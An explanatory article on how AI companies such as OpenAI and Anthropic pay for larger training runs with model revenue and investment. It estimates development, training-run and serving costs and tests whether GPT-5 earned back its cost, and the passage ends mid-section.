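# How AI companies use sales of current models to pay for larger training runs

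## What the funding loop is and how it began

The funding loop is the cycle in which an AI company sells access to its current models and puts the proceeds towards a larger model, which it then sells in turn. Investors and lenders also contribute money, largely because sales are growing. The loop centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. Companies that build them include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

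In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), calls the cycle a flywheel, in which spending on computing power leads to better models, better models bring in more users, and the revenue from those users "funds the next wave of compute and innovation".

### One turn of the loop

A turn starts with training. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers, over an enormous quantity of arithmetic, until the model predicts text well and then until it performs tasks well. The training run is the computation that produces the model. Before the final run, the one whose result goes on sale, developers do many smaller experimental ones. All of this needs compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, which developers buy, lease or rent, mostly from cloud companies. (They often state it in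 gigawatts, after the electrical power the data centres draw.)

AI companies spend money on a model long before customers pay for it. In June 2026, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, described "a really big upfront cost" to train and run models. She guessed that frontier companies would keep needing outside capital, and thought the stock market was well suited to providing it (PYMNTS, *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*, 2026). Anthropic listed its shares that November.

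Next the developer tests what the model can do and what harm it could cause, then releases it. The public uses it in an app, and other companies use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer now also has to pay for serving, or inference, which means running the finished model for users. The cost of a training run doesn't depend on how many people use the model, but every request adds to the cost of serving. Only the revenue left after paying for serving can go towards the next model.

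AI companies then raise money from investors. Anthropic went through several steps of the loop on 28 May 2026, according to Tech Brew. It released a new model, Claude Opus 4.8, and announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had grown fivefold in five months to $47 billion, so the new investment exceeded a full year of revenue at that pace. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the money would help the company serve demand and stay at the research frontier. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* quotes Rao and lists the compute deals that accompanied the growth, which totalled more than ten gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, from Google and Broadcom, and from SpaceX. By comparison, OpenAI's entire compute in 2025 was about 1.9 gigawatts.

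Most of the investors' money was still in the bank five months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus that Anthropic published in October, counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion on hand. The cash was meant for future bills. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, found hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments (contracts to buy or lease compute in future years) in the same prospectus. Williams concluded that Anthropic's annual revenue would also have to grow to hundreds of billions to recoup that spending.

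The last step is to train the larger model, though the cycles overlap. Friar writes that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance, and a developer has usually started work on the next model before the current one reaches customers. A model sold while its successor is in development is an intermediate model.

None of this would make sense if a larger run did not give a better model. Developers' confidence that it will rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers have measured across many training runs. They relate the compute that goes into a model to its loss, a score of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model and its training data grow in proportion, loss falls along a smooth curve:

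L = E + k·C^(−α)

Here C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. The exponent α is small. Take 0.05 as an illustration: ten times the compute then cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 percent, and the next 11 percent takes ten times as much again. Steady gains from scale alone therefore need runs that grow by multiples, and so do the bills. The curve lets a developer estimate the loss of an expensive run from cheap ones before paying for it. It gives no estimate of which skills will come with the lower loss, or what customers will pay for them. (Better algorithms and data also lower the loss, so compute is only part of the story.)

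### Three aims behind the word "deployment"

Developers call the release of a model its deployment. They deploy models to earn money, to learn from use, and to let society adapt. Customers find faults and uses that a developer's staff did not think of. The core of the safety argument for gradual release is that if models arrive in modest steps, schools, employers, security teams and lawmakers experience each level of ability before the next one comes.

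One release can serve more than one aim. When it launched its first API in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) described commercial products as one way to secure enough funding, and said it would work with partners to see what problems arise when people use AI systems in the real world. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* likewise says that growing adoption brings both revenue and "real-world feedback". At the 2020 launch, OpenAI also promised to broaden access over time, because it wanted to be able to cut off customers who misused the model, which it could not do after publishing the model for anyone to download. That reason differs from the adaptation aim, though the promise sounds similar.

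Earning revenue, learning from use and giving people time to adapt can require different release dates. Suppose a company finishes a model in March that is far better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software. To earn revenue, it should sell the model in March, before a rival has something similar. To learn from use, it needs a few hundred varied testers in March and then a pause to act on what they report, and it need not charge them. (OpenAI's 2020 API began as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).) To give people time to adapt, it would wait until the maintainers of widely used software had been able to find and repair the flaws. Adaptation can also call for an earlier release than the market does. An improvement too small to justify a marketing campaign may still be worth releasing if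 the alternative is one large jump a year later.

A company's statement that it deploys models gradually for safety, or to learn, does not establish why it released a model on a particular day.

### From nonprofit to first product

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. By AGI it meant, roughly, a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. In March 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control, and the main reason it gave was the cost of compute. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, that it had decided to grow much faster than planned, and that it would need billions of dollars for cloud compute, staff and supercomputers. Investors could now buy in, with a limit on what they could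 earn. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI called the arrangement "capped-profit". (It gave up the cap in 2025.)

Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme published a transcript of a later talk that makes the same case more bluntly (STVP, 2024). The speaker would have preferred OpenAI to remain a nonprofit until its mission was complete, but said that large neural networks need compute, "end of story", and that most of the money AI start-ups raise goes straight to cloud providers.

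In March 2019 there was no funding loop, because OpenAI had nothing to sell and no plan to sell anything. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would work on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. This position weakened in stages. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) conceded when announcing the deal that a product was the "most obvious way to cover costs", but rejected the idea because it "would mean changing our focus". It chose instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as preferred partner. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, told Fortune (2019) that the licensing was meant to fund the work on AGI. The magazine also noted that some of Microsoft's billion might flow back to Microsoft as payment for cloud computing. By October Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More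 Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, was calling the sum petty cash next to what OpenAI would need.

OpenAI released its API in June 2020, fifteen months after saying it was not making products. The API gave outside developers access to GPT-3, a model that continues or answers the text it receives. OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model, and the first was that sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. By September, OpenAI (2020) was calling the API its first commercial product, had received tens of thousands of applications to use it, and had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft.

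ChatGPT, which put a model of this kind behind a simple chat window, came out in November 2022. OpenAI launched it as a "research preview", in other words to learn from use, and Friar writes that nobody had predicted how widely people would take it up. Paid subscriptions came next, then plans for workplaces and charges by usage, and later advertising. Friar sets the growth in revenue beside the growth in compute:

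| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's compute (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Annualised revenue (billions of dollars) | 2 | 6 | more than 20 |

Friar takes the match as evidence that more compute would have brought more revenue sooner. She may be right, but three pairs of numbers aren't enough to establish that. Every sale uses compute, so a company whose sales grow tenfold will need much more of it, whatever caused the growth. Investors were also paying for part of the expansion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March 2026 funding round, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), about six times the annualised revenue in the last column.

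### Anthropic's forecast of 2023

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in part because they thought it was too focused on commercial products, according to Fortune. Anthropic first described itself as mainly a safety research organisation, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw commercial opportunities from the start. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's fundraising documents. They set out a plan to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries, according to VentureBeat. In a sentence that people have argued about since, Anthropic told investors that companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire, 2023).

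The funding loop is one way a leading AI company could pull further ahead. The company with the best model sells the most, can afford the largest next run, and comes out of it with a bigger lead. Another way is that good enough models speed up AI research itself. Anthropic still puts great weight on this second mechanism. Mowshowitz reads its 2026 prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI. But its rivals are also using AI to speed up their research. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that by August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every day of human work.

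The forecast concerns the model generations after 2026, so nobody can judge it yet. But if "anyone" includes the other leading companies, events in 2026 already count against it. OpenAI had the early lead. By late May 2026, Anthropic had passed it on valuation and on annualised revenue ($47 billion against an estimated $30 to $33 billion), and The Philadelphia Inquirer described OpenAI as playing catch-up. Over the next quarter, the advantage moved back toward OpenAI. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI between July and September, and blamed several unpopular Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two reversals in about half a year are hard to reconcile with a lead that keeps growing until rivals can't catch up.

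OpenAI has since made a similar pitch. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2027 and called its own lead "materially ahead and widening". The figures for Anthropic are a competitor's estimates, in a document meant to attract money. They also put Anthropic behind on compute in 2025, shortly before it overtook OpenAI on revenue, so having more compute has not reliably led to higher sales.

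The forecast looks more accurate if "anyone" means newcomers. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, reached the leading group, but it did so before the window closed, and it merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. It is unclear whether a company starting now could join that group using customers' money.

### Other ways to pay

A developer can also pay for training with money from an older business. Google and Meta earned large profits from advertising long before either had a frontier model to sell, so a bad year for model sales need not stop their next training run. They can also recover the cost through better search results or better-aimed advertisements, without charging anyone for the model. But the older business does not always cover the full cost. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)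 took as a sign that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting.

A developer can also rely on investors alone, as OpenAI LP did in its first year. The purest recent example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded with two others in June 2024. Its only goal was to build a safe system able to do anything a person can, and it intended to work directly toward that. Most public information about its early funding comes from press reports. IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, and $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Google's parent company and the chip maker Nvidia took part in the second round.

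Investors in a company like this have no sales figures to go by. The same article reports that Nvidia took a further, "substantial" stake in SSI in July 2026, after a rare look at its unpublished research. SSI still had no product, but *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) adds that it expected the deal to multiply its compute tenfold within twelve months. SSI has no customers to serve, but it has also raised much less money than Anthropic. Its total was about $7 billion by late August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), or roughly a ninth of what Anthropic raised in its May round alone. SSI's freedom from customers may be temporary, since Globes also reported that it could be about to unveil its first product, a little over two years after its founding.

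## What it costs to develop a frontier model

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which uses figures from leaked audited accounts that the Financial Times also checked. That was almost one and a half times its revenue of $13.07 billion. Garfinkle (2026) repeats the revenue figure in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, but finds the full set of figures somewhat baffling. The roughly $7 billion that SSI had raised by August 2026 would have paid for less than five months of OpenAI's 2025 research and development.

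### What the money buys

Compute is the largest cost of developing a frontier model. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, and Zitron thinks most of that went to training. That spending would cover experiments and failed runs as well as final runs.

Staff are the next largest cost. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the average base salary at OpenAI is about $310,000 and that benefits add about 40 percent. OpenAI also awarded its employees $6 billion in stock in 2025. The analysis assumes that 60 percent of staff costs went to research and development and the rest to running the products, which would put the cost of research staff at a little over $4 billion, most of it in stock. Paying employees in stock dilutes the existing owners, but it doesn't use cash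 that could otherwise rent chips.

Data costs are harder to estimate. Developers collect text from the web, license some of it, pay specialists to write and grade examples, and use existing models to generate more. Generating this synthetic data is a compute cost. Zitron's figures do not separate data from other research spending. Subtracting the Microsoft payments and estimated staff costs from the $19.18 billion leaves about $4 billion to cover data purchases and any research compute OpenAI rented from other companies.

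A developer pays for chips separately only if it owns them. OpenAI rented nearly all of its chips in 2024. Anthropic also rents. It uses its own software to assign jobs to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### The final run is a small part of the bill

When people quote the cost of training a model, they usually mean the final run. Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to final runs, and the answer was about a fourteenth of the total:

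| OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Final runs of released models | about 0.5 |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | about 4.5 |
| Serving | 1.8 |

Epoch AI took the totals from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year are projections. It then estimated the cost of each model's final training run and subtracted these costs from the totals. The documents listed $1 billion of research compute "amortized over multiple years", meaning that OpenAI had spent more than $1 billion and was spreading the expense. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which makes the full expense $2 billion. A three-year period would add another $1 billion to research and make the final runs an even smaller share of the total.

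A tenfold gap at one company in one year could be a fluke. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

| | Research compute (millions of dollars) | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
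| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 216 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 141 | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating data, testing ideas before committing to them, and unreleased models. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally less on exploration, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. The share MiniMax spent on final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12 percent. I would not read much into the differences between three companies, but at all three the final run was well under a quarter of the research compute.

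These shares of spending are not quite the same as shares of computation, because the developer pays for chips even when they sit idle. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone works out why a job failed, and less so during a final run.

Including staff costs widens the gap. OpenAI's total research and development expense in 2024 was $7.81 billion according to the leaked accounts, roughly sixteen times the cost of the final training runs. But that figure covers a year of work on every model in progress, including some released later. Estimating the development cost of one model requires deciding which experiments to count. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it is unclear whether to include work on o1 and o3, the reasoning models that preceded it. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that there is no clean way to divide the spending. They counted everything OpenAI spent on research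 between the release of o3 in April 2025 and the release of GPT-5, and got about $5 billion.

### How to price a run

For a developer that rents its chips, the price of a run is the number of chips, times the hours they run, times the hourly price. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, is the best-documented recent case. Epoch AI inferred the size of the cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It put the run at 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle give:

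65,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours = 187 million chip-hours

187 million chip-hours × $2 = $374 million

The run's estimated cost ranges from $130 million, with every input at its lowest value, to $1.2 billion, with every input at its highest. Both extremes are unlikely, but outsiders know the cost of even the best-documented run only to within a factor of a few.

Often nobody outside knows the number of chips, but researchers can estimate how many arithmetic operations the training took. Denain and Wu then use this formula:

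cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the usual precision. If it achieves a quarter of that, the run needs about 22 million chip-hours, or $45 million at $2 an hour. Halving utilisation would double the cost, just as doubling the hourly price would. Utilisation is especially low in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. Much of that stage is spent generating answers, which keeps chips less busy than ordinary training does, so each useful operation costs more.

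A developer that owns its chips has no hourly price to look up. Instead it spreads the purchase price over the years for which the chips will be useful and charges the run for the time it takes up. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* has figures from May 2026 that allow an up-to-date example. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. Suppose that a developer uses all of it for a three-month run, and that everything in it lasts five years:

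$38 billion ÷ 5 + $0.9 billion = $8.5 billion a year

$8.5 billion ÷ 4 = about $2.1 billion for the run

The useful life is the weak point in this calculation. If better chips make the centre obsolete after three years, the same run costs $3.4 billion. (Buildings and power lines outlast servers, so a single lifetime for everything is a simplification.)

Renting the same capacity would probably cost more. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s by Epoch AI's conversion, or roughly 900,000 per gigawatt. Renting 900,000 H100s for three months at $2 an hour each would cost $3.9 billion. The difference would come partly from the cloud company's profit and partly from using the price of the H100, an older chip, since newer chips do the same work for less.

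The price of compute also depends on the length of the contract. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. The company said this capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The same training run could therefore cost quite different amounts at two companies, or at one company in different quarters.

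### How fast the cost has grown

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) gives the standard historical estimate. It uses the ownership method, which counts a share of the computing cluster's cost, based on how much of the cluster's life the training run used, and adds the cost of energy. The cost of training the largest models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, according to Epoch AI, which publishes the data. About half of the cost was for the main processors, and the rest was for other hardware and energy.

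The cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. Google's translation system GNMT cost about $200,000 to train in 2016, in 2023 dollars. Eight years of growth at that rate would raise the cost 1,100-fold, to about $220 million, and the most advanced models of the period did cost hundreds of millions. The trend leaves out salaries and most experiments, which make up most of the cost of developing a model.

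The newest estimates cover whole companies' spending, not single training runs. In November 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion for services of all kinds in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026. These totals include the cost of serving models to users, so they can grow faster than 2.4 times a year even if the trend for single runs hasn't changed. It is hard to tell whether that trend has continued, because the leading developers no longer publish enough about their runs.

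In 2024, Amodei told the journalist Ezra Klein that models at the time cost about $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three, and that those already in training, due later that year or early the next, cost closer to $1 billion. For 2025 and 2026 he expected "more towards $5 or $10 billion", The Decoder reported. He gave a higher forecast on a podcast the same year, expecting runs of $10 billion or $100 billion in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*.

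Both forecasts look too high so far for final training runs. GPT-4.5 probably cost less than half of the $1 billion he had in mind for its generation, though the top of Epoch AI's range reaches it. Anthropic could not have paid for a $5 billion run in the first nine months of 2025, because it spent $4.4 billion on all its compute in that period, including serving its models. If OpenAI spent a tenth of its research compute on final runs in 2025, as it had in 2024, those runs cost about $1 billion in total. Budgets in 2026 are large enough for a $5 billion run, and one may have happened without anyone publishing its cost. A $100 billion run in 2026 would cost twice what OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute that year.

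Amodei's estimate looks more accurate if "cost" means something broader. The $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research in the four months before GPT-5 is at the bottom of the range he gave Klein. If he meant the price of the data centre used for training, one gigawatt already costs $38 billion, well over $10 billion. He spoke only of what models cost "to train", which could mean any of these.

### Development against serving

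According to recent figures, both companies spend much more on developing models than on serving them. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and development's share is development spending divided by the total for development and serving.

| | Serving | Development | Development's share | What is counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 (Zitron) | 2.65 | 7.81 | 75% | cost of revenue; all research and development |
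| OpenAI, 2025 (Zitron) | 7.5 | 19.18 | 72% | the same |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2.7 | 4.1 | 60% | compute only |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (Kahn) | 2.4 | 9.7 | 80% | disputed, see below |

The first Anthropic row is Epoch AI's estimate from press reports, made before Anthropic published its accounts. The OpenAI rows use cost of revenue as a rough proxy for serving costs. This figure may include too much, because OpenAI pays Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, and ordinary accounting rules count that payment as a cost of revenue even though it isn't a cost of running models. It may also leave out some serving costs. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's serving compute in 2025 went to free users, and they suspect that OpenAI booked some of that as marketing.

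The 2026 figures for Anthropic's compute spending conflict. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the prospectus that the company spent $2.4 billion in six months on serving and $9.7 billion on "computing and infrastructure costs for research and development", a total of $12.1 billion. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives total compute and infrastructure expense for the same six months as $8.945 billion.

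The lower total is almost certainly right. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors that uses the amended prospectus, gives $18.808 billion for nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which leaves exactly $8.945 billion for the first half. Kahn also writes that Anthropic earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. Forlini's figures for the second quarter match that ratio, with $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute. If compute had cost $12.1 billion in the first half, the ratio for those six months would have been about 1.3.

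The $9.7 billion was most likely Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including salaries and stock, and was labeled "computing" by mistake. This is a guess from the arithmetic, which the published coverage does not confirm or rule out. If the $2.4 billion for serving is correct and all of it is compute, at most about $6.5 billion of compute went to development. That would be 73 percent of total compute, close to OpenAI's split. Development's share was lower if Anthropic recorded some serving costs under other headings, such as free use under marketing.

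On the same reading, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on development in half a year in early 2026, an annual rate of $19.4 billion and almost exactly OpenAI's pace in 2025. Before the accounts leaked, Sevilla and colleagues had estimated OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending at about $15 billion. The audited figure is 28 percent higher. If their estimate was too low by the same percentage every month, OpenAI spent closer to $6.4 billion than $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5.

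### What a developer pays before the first sale

A developer pays for the experiments, the data, the researchers' time, the final training run and the testing before it releases a model, so the money is spent even if the model disappoints or a rival releases a better one the week before. Denain and Wu account for the delay between spending and release by matching each company's spending to the models it released a quarter later.

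Serving costs depend on use, so a developer whose sales fall can cut them, at least if it hasn't committed to paying for the chips regardless. The money spent on training is already gone and doesn't depend on how many customers the model has, so having more customers lowers the training cost per customer. A $2 billion run costs $2,000 per customer with a million customers and $20 with a hundred million.

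A developer also has to pay for some serving capacity early, because it must guess how much customers will want before it has a model to show them. In its third quarter, Anthropic had guessed too low, bought extra capacity at short notice for a higher price, and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations also contributed to the swing. A developer that guesses too high pays for idle chips, though it can use some of them for research.

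### Why cheaper computing has not lowered the bill

The price of any fixed level of ability keeps falling because chips and the methods for training and running models keep improving. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 (*Data Insights*) that the world's capacity to serve AI agents, which make many requests per task, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while available computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before.

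Customers respond to lower prices by using more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 follow this pattern. The company estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, and compute costs rose by $4.3 billion.

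Developers choose to spend the savings from more efficient training on better models. Suppose better methods let a company reproduce last year's $300 million model for $100 million. It could keep the $200 million, but it would then be selling last year's model against this year's rivals. If it spends $300 million again, it gets the equivalent of a $900 million run with last year's methods. If it also triples its budget to $900 million, it gets the equivalent of a $2.7 billion run. Because loss falls so slowly with scale, a company that wants a clearly better model has a strong reason to combine better methods with a larger budget, so spending keeps rising even as training becomes more efficient.

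Companies a little behind the frontier benefit from falling prices in a different way, because they can aim for a level of ability that someone else has already reached, using methods that have partly leaked or that they can infer from the finished product. Some also train on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. Z.ai's spending on research compute in the year to mid-2025 was about 4 percent of OpenAI's in 2024. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on a measure of cybersecurity skills. Z.ai has probably raised its spending a good deal since 2025, so the 4 percent figure does not measure what GLM-5.3 cost. Still, a lead of about half a year gives the leading companies little time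 to earn back several billion dollars.

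## Does a model earn back what it cost?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that frontier models earn back their cost, but that this is hard to see in AI companies' yearly accounts. He made the argument in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a podcast interview of 6 August 2025. The host, John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked how a business can work when it spends so much up front on something that loses value quickly.

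### Each model as its own company

Amodei answered with an example. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. During 2024 the company also trains a successor for $1 billion. That one brings in $2 billion in 2025, when the company is already spending $10 billion on the next. In millions of dollars:

| | Revenue from the model trained the year before | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
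| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | −800 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 |

The company loses more money every year, but Amodei said each model would be profitable if it were a separate company, because it takes in twice what it cost. The losses arise because the company spends much more on the next model while the last one is still bringing in money. He expected this to end either when models reach the largest size anyone can build, which would leave a very profitable business, or when they stop improving, which would leave the developer with one huge wasted investment.

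Amodei called the example "cartoonish" and assumed that serving costs would not wipe out the profit. But a model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million fails to pay for itself if serving it takes more than half the revenue. Anthropic's serving costs were far above that threshold in 2024. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, puts its 2024 gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving) at −94 percent, which means Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of sales. At that margin, the first model in the example would have lost another $188 million after it went on sale.

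When Amodei repeated the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he included the cost of serving the model. In this version, a model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to serve, so it makes a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses money because it is spending $10 billion on the model's successor. He again said the numbers were stylised and did not describe Anthropic.

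Both versions assume that a model costing ten times as much will earn about ten times as much. Amodei based this partly on conversations with customers. He told Collison that pharmaceutical companies often say a model is worth about ten times as much to them if it improves from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart doctoral student. In *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Dubach identifies customers' willingness to keep paying for improvements as one of the example's assumptions. This assumption held up well at Anthropic for two years. Revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article on the company's prospectus.

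Amodei did not specify what the cost of a model includes, or why it should sell for a full year. Both matter a great deal to the result, and a single number makes it easier to see how much. The repayment ratio, r, is a model's lifetime gross profit divided by the cost of developing it:

r = (monthly revenue × gross margin × months of lifetime) ÷ development cost

A model's lifetime is the period when it is its developer's leading product, before a successor or a rival displaces it. A model with an r of 1 has exactly earned back its cost. In Amodei's 2026 example, r is 3.

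### Epoch AI's test on GPT-5

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made the same claim as Amodei. Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5 in January 2026 and revised their figures in March after learning that serving had cost more than they first thought.

OpenAI does not publish revenue for individual models, so the researchers counted revenue from everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from its release on 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. This "GPT-5 bundle" includes ChatGPT subscriptions, the API, the GPT-5.1 update and older models such as GPT-4o.

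The revenue estimate is based on two public figures. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If it grew exponentially at a steady rate between those points, it averaged about $1.5 billion a month over the four months, or $6 billion in total.

For serving, they started from a report that OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was 33 percent. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that implies $8.8 billion of serving costs for the year. The bundle brought in a little under half of the year's revenue, so they assigned it the same share of the serving bill, about $4.1 billion, and added $0.2 billion for servers and networking. After rounding, $6 billion of revenue minus $4 billion of serving leaves $2 billion of gross profit. (The unrounded margin is about 30 percent.)

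For the development cost, they used their estimate of about $5 billion for research between the releases of o3, on 16 April, and GPT-5:

r = $2 billion ÷ $5 billion = 0.4

GPT-5 earned back about 40 cents of each dollar spent in the four months before its launch.

Sevilla and colleagues calculated the gross margin many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from plausible ranges. In 90 percent of the results, the margin fell between 25 and 45 percent. With development costs fixed at $5 billion, that gives an r between 0.3 and about 0.55. They gave no such range for the development cost, although it is less certain than the gross profit.

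One step in their estimate of that cost looks wrong, though a second error nearly cancels it. They assigned 35 percent of the year's research spending to the 113 days between o3 and GPT-5. Those days make up 31 percent of the year and centre on early June, so if spending rose all year, as they assume, the period's share must be less than 31 percent. At their growth rate of 2.3-fold a year, it is about 29 percent, or $4.3 billion of the $15 billion they estimated for 2025. But their total for the year was also too low. The audited figure is $19.18 billion, and 29 percent of that is about $5.5 billion, close to their original $5.25 billion.

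How free users are counted matters more. In 2025, OpenAI spent $4.5 billion serving paying users and around $4 billion serving free ones. Epoch AI counts both as serving costs. Counting free use as advertising instead would raise the gross margin to roughly 66 percent and r to 0.8. That choice is defensible because many subscribers start as free users, but OpenAI still has to cover the expense.

Other costs lower the return. The analysis estimates that over the four months, staff who ran the products cost about $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion, and offices, lawyers and administration $0.2 billion. After these costs, OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for any research. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue. Sevilla and colleagues left this payment out because it divides the proceeds between two companies and has little to do with whether AI models can pay for themselves.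 Deducting it would lower r to about 0.16.

### What counts as the cost of a model

The release of o3 is an arbitrary starting point, and other ways of counting GPT-5's cost give very different answers:

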